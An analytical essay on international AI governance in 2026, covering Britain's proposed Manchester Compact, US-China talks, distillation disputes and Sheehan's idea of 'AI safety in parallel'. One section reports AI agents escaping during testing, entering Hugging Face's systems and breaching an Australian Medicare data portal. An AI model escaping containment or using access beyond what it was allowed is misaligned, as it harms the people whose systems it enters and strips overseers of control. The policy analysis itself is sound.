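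The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), proposes a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, the danger that the first Beijing red line is meant to prevent. The compact's four subjects do not include a limit on self-improvement, though negotiators could add one under human oversight.

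Britain fits Haas's theory better than Washington does, because British experts have held official posts since the government set up its safety institute in 2023. China Focus gives the example of Jade Leung, who worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and then at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. Britain also acted early, as Haas would expect, by hosting the first AI safety summit. But Britain also has an obvious interest in rules that bind other countries' AI companies, because it has few large ones itself.

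The compact may also delay a British AI law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Burnham may sincerely believe that national rules are useless on their own, but a prime minister who wanted to avoid an unpopular bill could give the same reason. Burnham could remove the doubt by requiring independent checks in Britain before other countries agree to them.

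### Did the incidents of 2026 send leaders to the experts?

Haas thinks leaders often look for expert help only after a shock, and several AI incidents in 2026 might count as such shocks. Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers contained it with help from an open-source model by the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026).

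Most of those cases happened in May or June, so they can hardly explain why Trump and Xi agreed in mid-May to hold talks. Some governments also learned of incidents late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September (Information Age, November 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

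The incidents fit the September decisions much better. By then the Hugging Face case was public and demands for regulation were growing, and within a week the United States had agreed to an incident channel with China and signed the accord. One would also expect officials who were thinking about incidents to agree to a channel for them.

It is harder to show that the leaders then turned to independent experts. OpenAI's own staff knew most about what its agents had done, and the company decided what to publish. The White House negotiated the accord with companies, one of which had caused much of the alarm. In the ozone case, university chemists and government scientists could measure the damage themselves, so chemical manufacturers could not keep it secret. After an AI shock, leaders may consult the company responsible before they consult anyone who could contradict it. Lists of the people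 who briefed American and Chinese negotiators in August and September would show whether this happened.

### Chips, copying and the race

Sixteen days before the September summit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). According to Xiao, the dispute had intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came surprisingly close to the best American models. Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions, and the Chinese commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard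 technique.

The dispute could make safety work harder. To show a rival how a test works, an evaluator may have to share an advanced model's answers to it, and the rival can use a large enough set of those answers for distillation. A company that suspects its rivals of copying will therefore want to share less, even about safety.

Xiao had asked both governments to avoid imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry that day about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile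 truce* (2026) expected the chip restrictions to strain relations further.

Rivalry did not stop the leaders from meeting, but it has limited what governments accept from the experts. The IDAIS signatories had blamed reckless competition, but after Shenzhen Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models. He could be right about cyberattacks, where better technology helps the defender, but a lead over China offers no protection against an American system that escapes its makers' control.

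### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks rivals can make progress without settling this argument. In what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risks because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two countries exchange warnings of new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. They also learn how seriously the other side takes each risk. The approach does not depend on a treaty, though one would be welcome.

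Schelling proposed in 1960 that each side hold back on condition that the other did too. Sheehan removes that condition, so his approach needs even less trust. It also gives experts a clear role, because a government that acts only in its own interest still has to know what that interest is.

An example with invented numbers shows where this works. Suppose an accident in either country would harm both equally, and a precaution taken in one country reduces the expected harm to each by 10 units. If the precaution costs 6 units, a self-interested government will adopt it even if the other does not, for a net gain of 4. If its officials wrongly think the precaution would spare their country only 4 units of harm, they will refuse, and a rival's scientists could help both countries by correcting them.

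If the precaution instead costs 15, a government that acts alone loses 5. If both act, each avoids 20 units of harm at a cost of 15, and so gains 5. But each would gain 10 if only the other acted, so both have a reason to wait. They need an agreement and a way to check that the other side keeps it, because better information will not solve this problem.

Parallel action should therefore work for measures that demand little of a country, such as incident reports and many tests. It is much less promising for a pause in development or a limit on self-improvement, which could make a country lose its lead. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

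Sheehan also warns against using the dialogue to trade Chinese safety promises for American chips, because half-hearted concessions would not make systems safe. The ABM Treaty is a partial counterexample, since Laird and Packard supported it for the advantage it offered and it still limited both sides for thirty years. But satellites could show whether the Soviet Union was building missile defences, whereas outsiders cannot yet check whether a laboratory has tested its model properly. Sheehan's warning is therefore stronger for AI than it would have been for missiles.

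Some of his other claims depend on the same missing measurements. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. That is sensible if both governments accept the two figures, but experts have no agreed way to calculate either. He also expects officials to learn in conversation whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk. They probably can, although he grants that officials who understand a danger may still not act on it.
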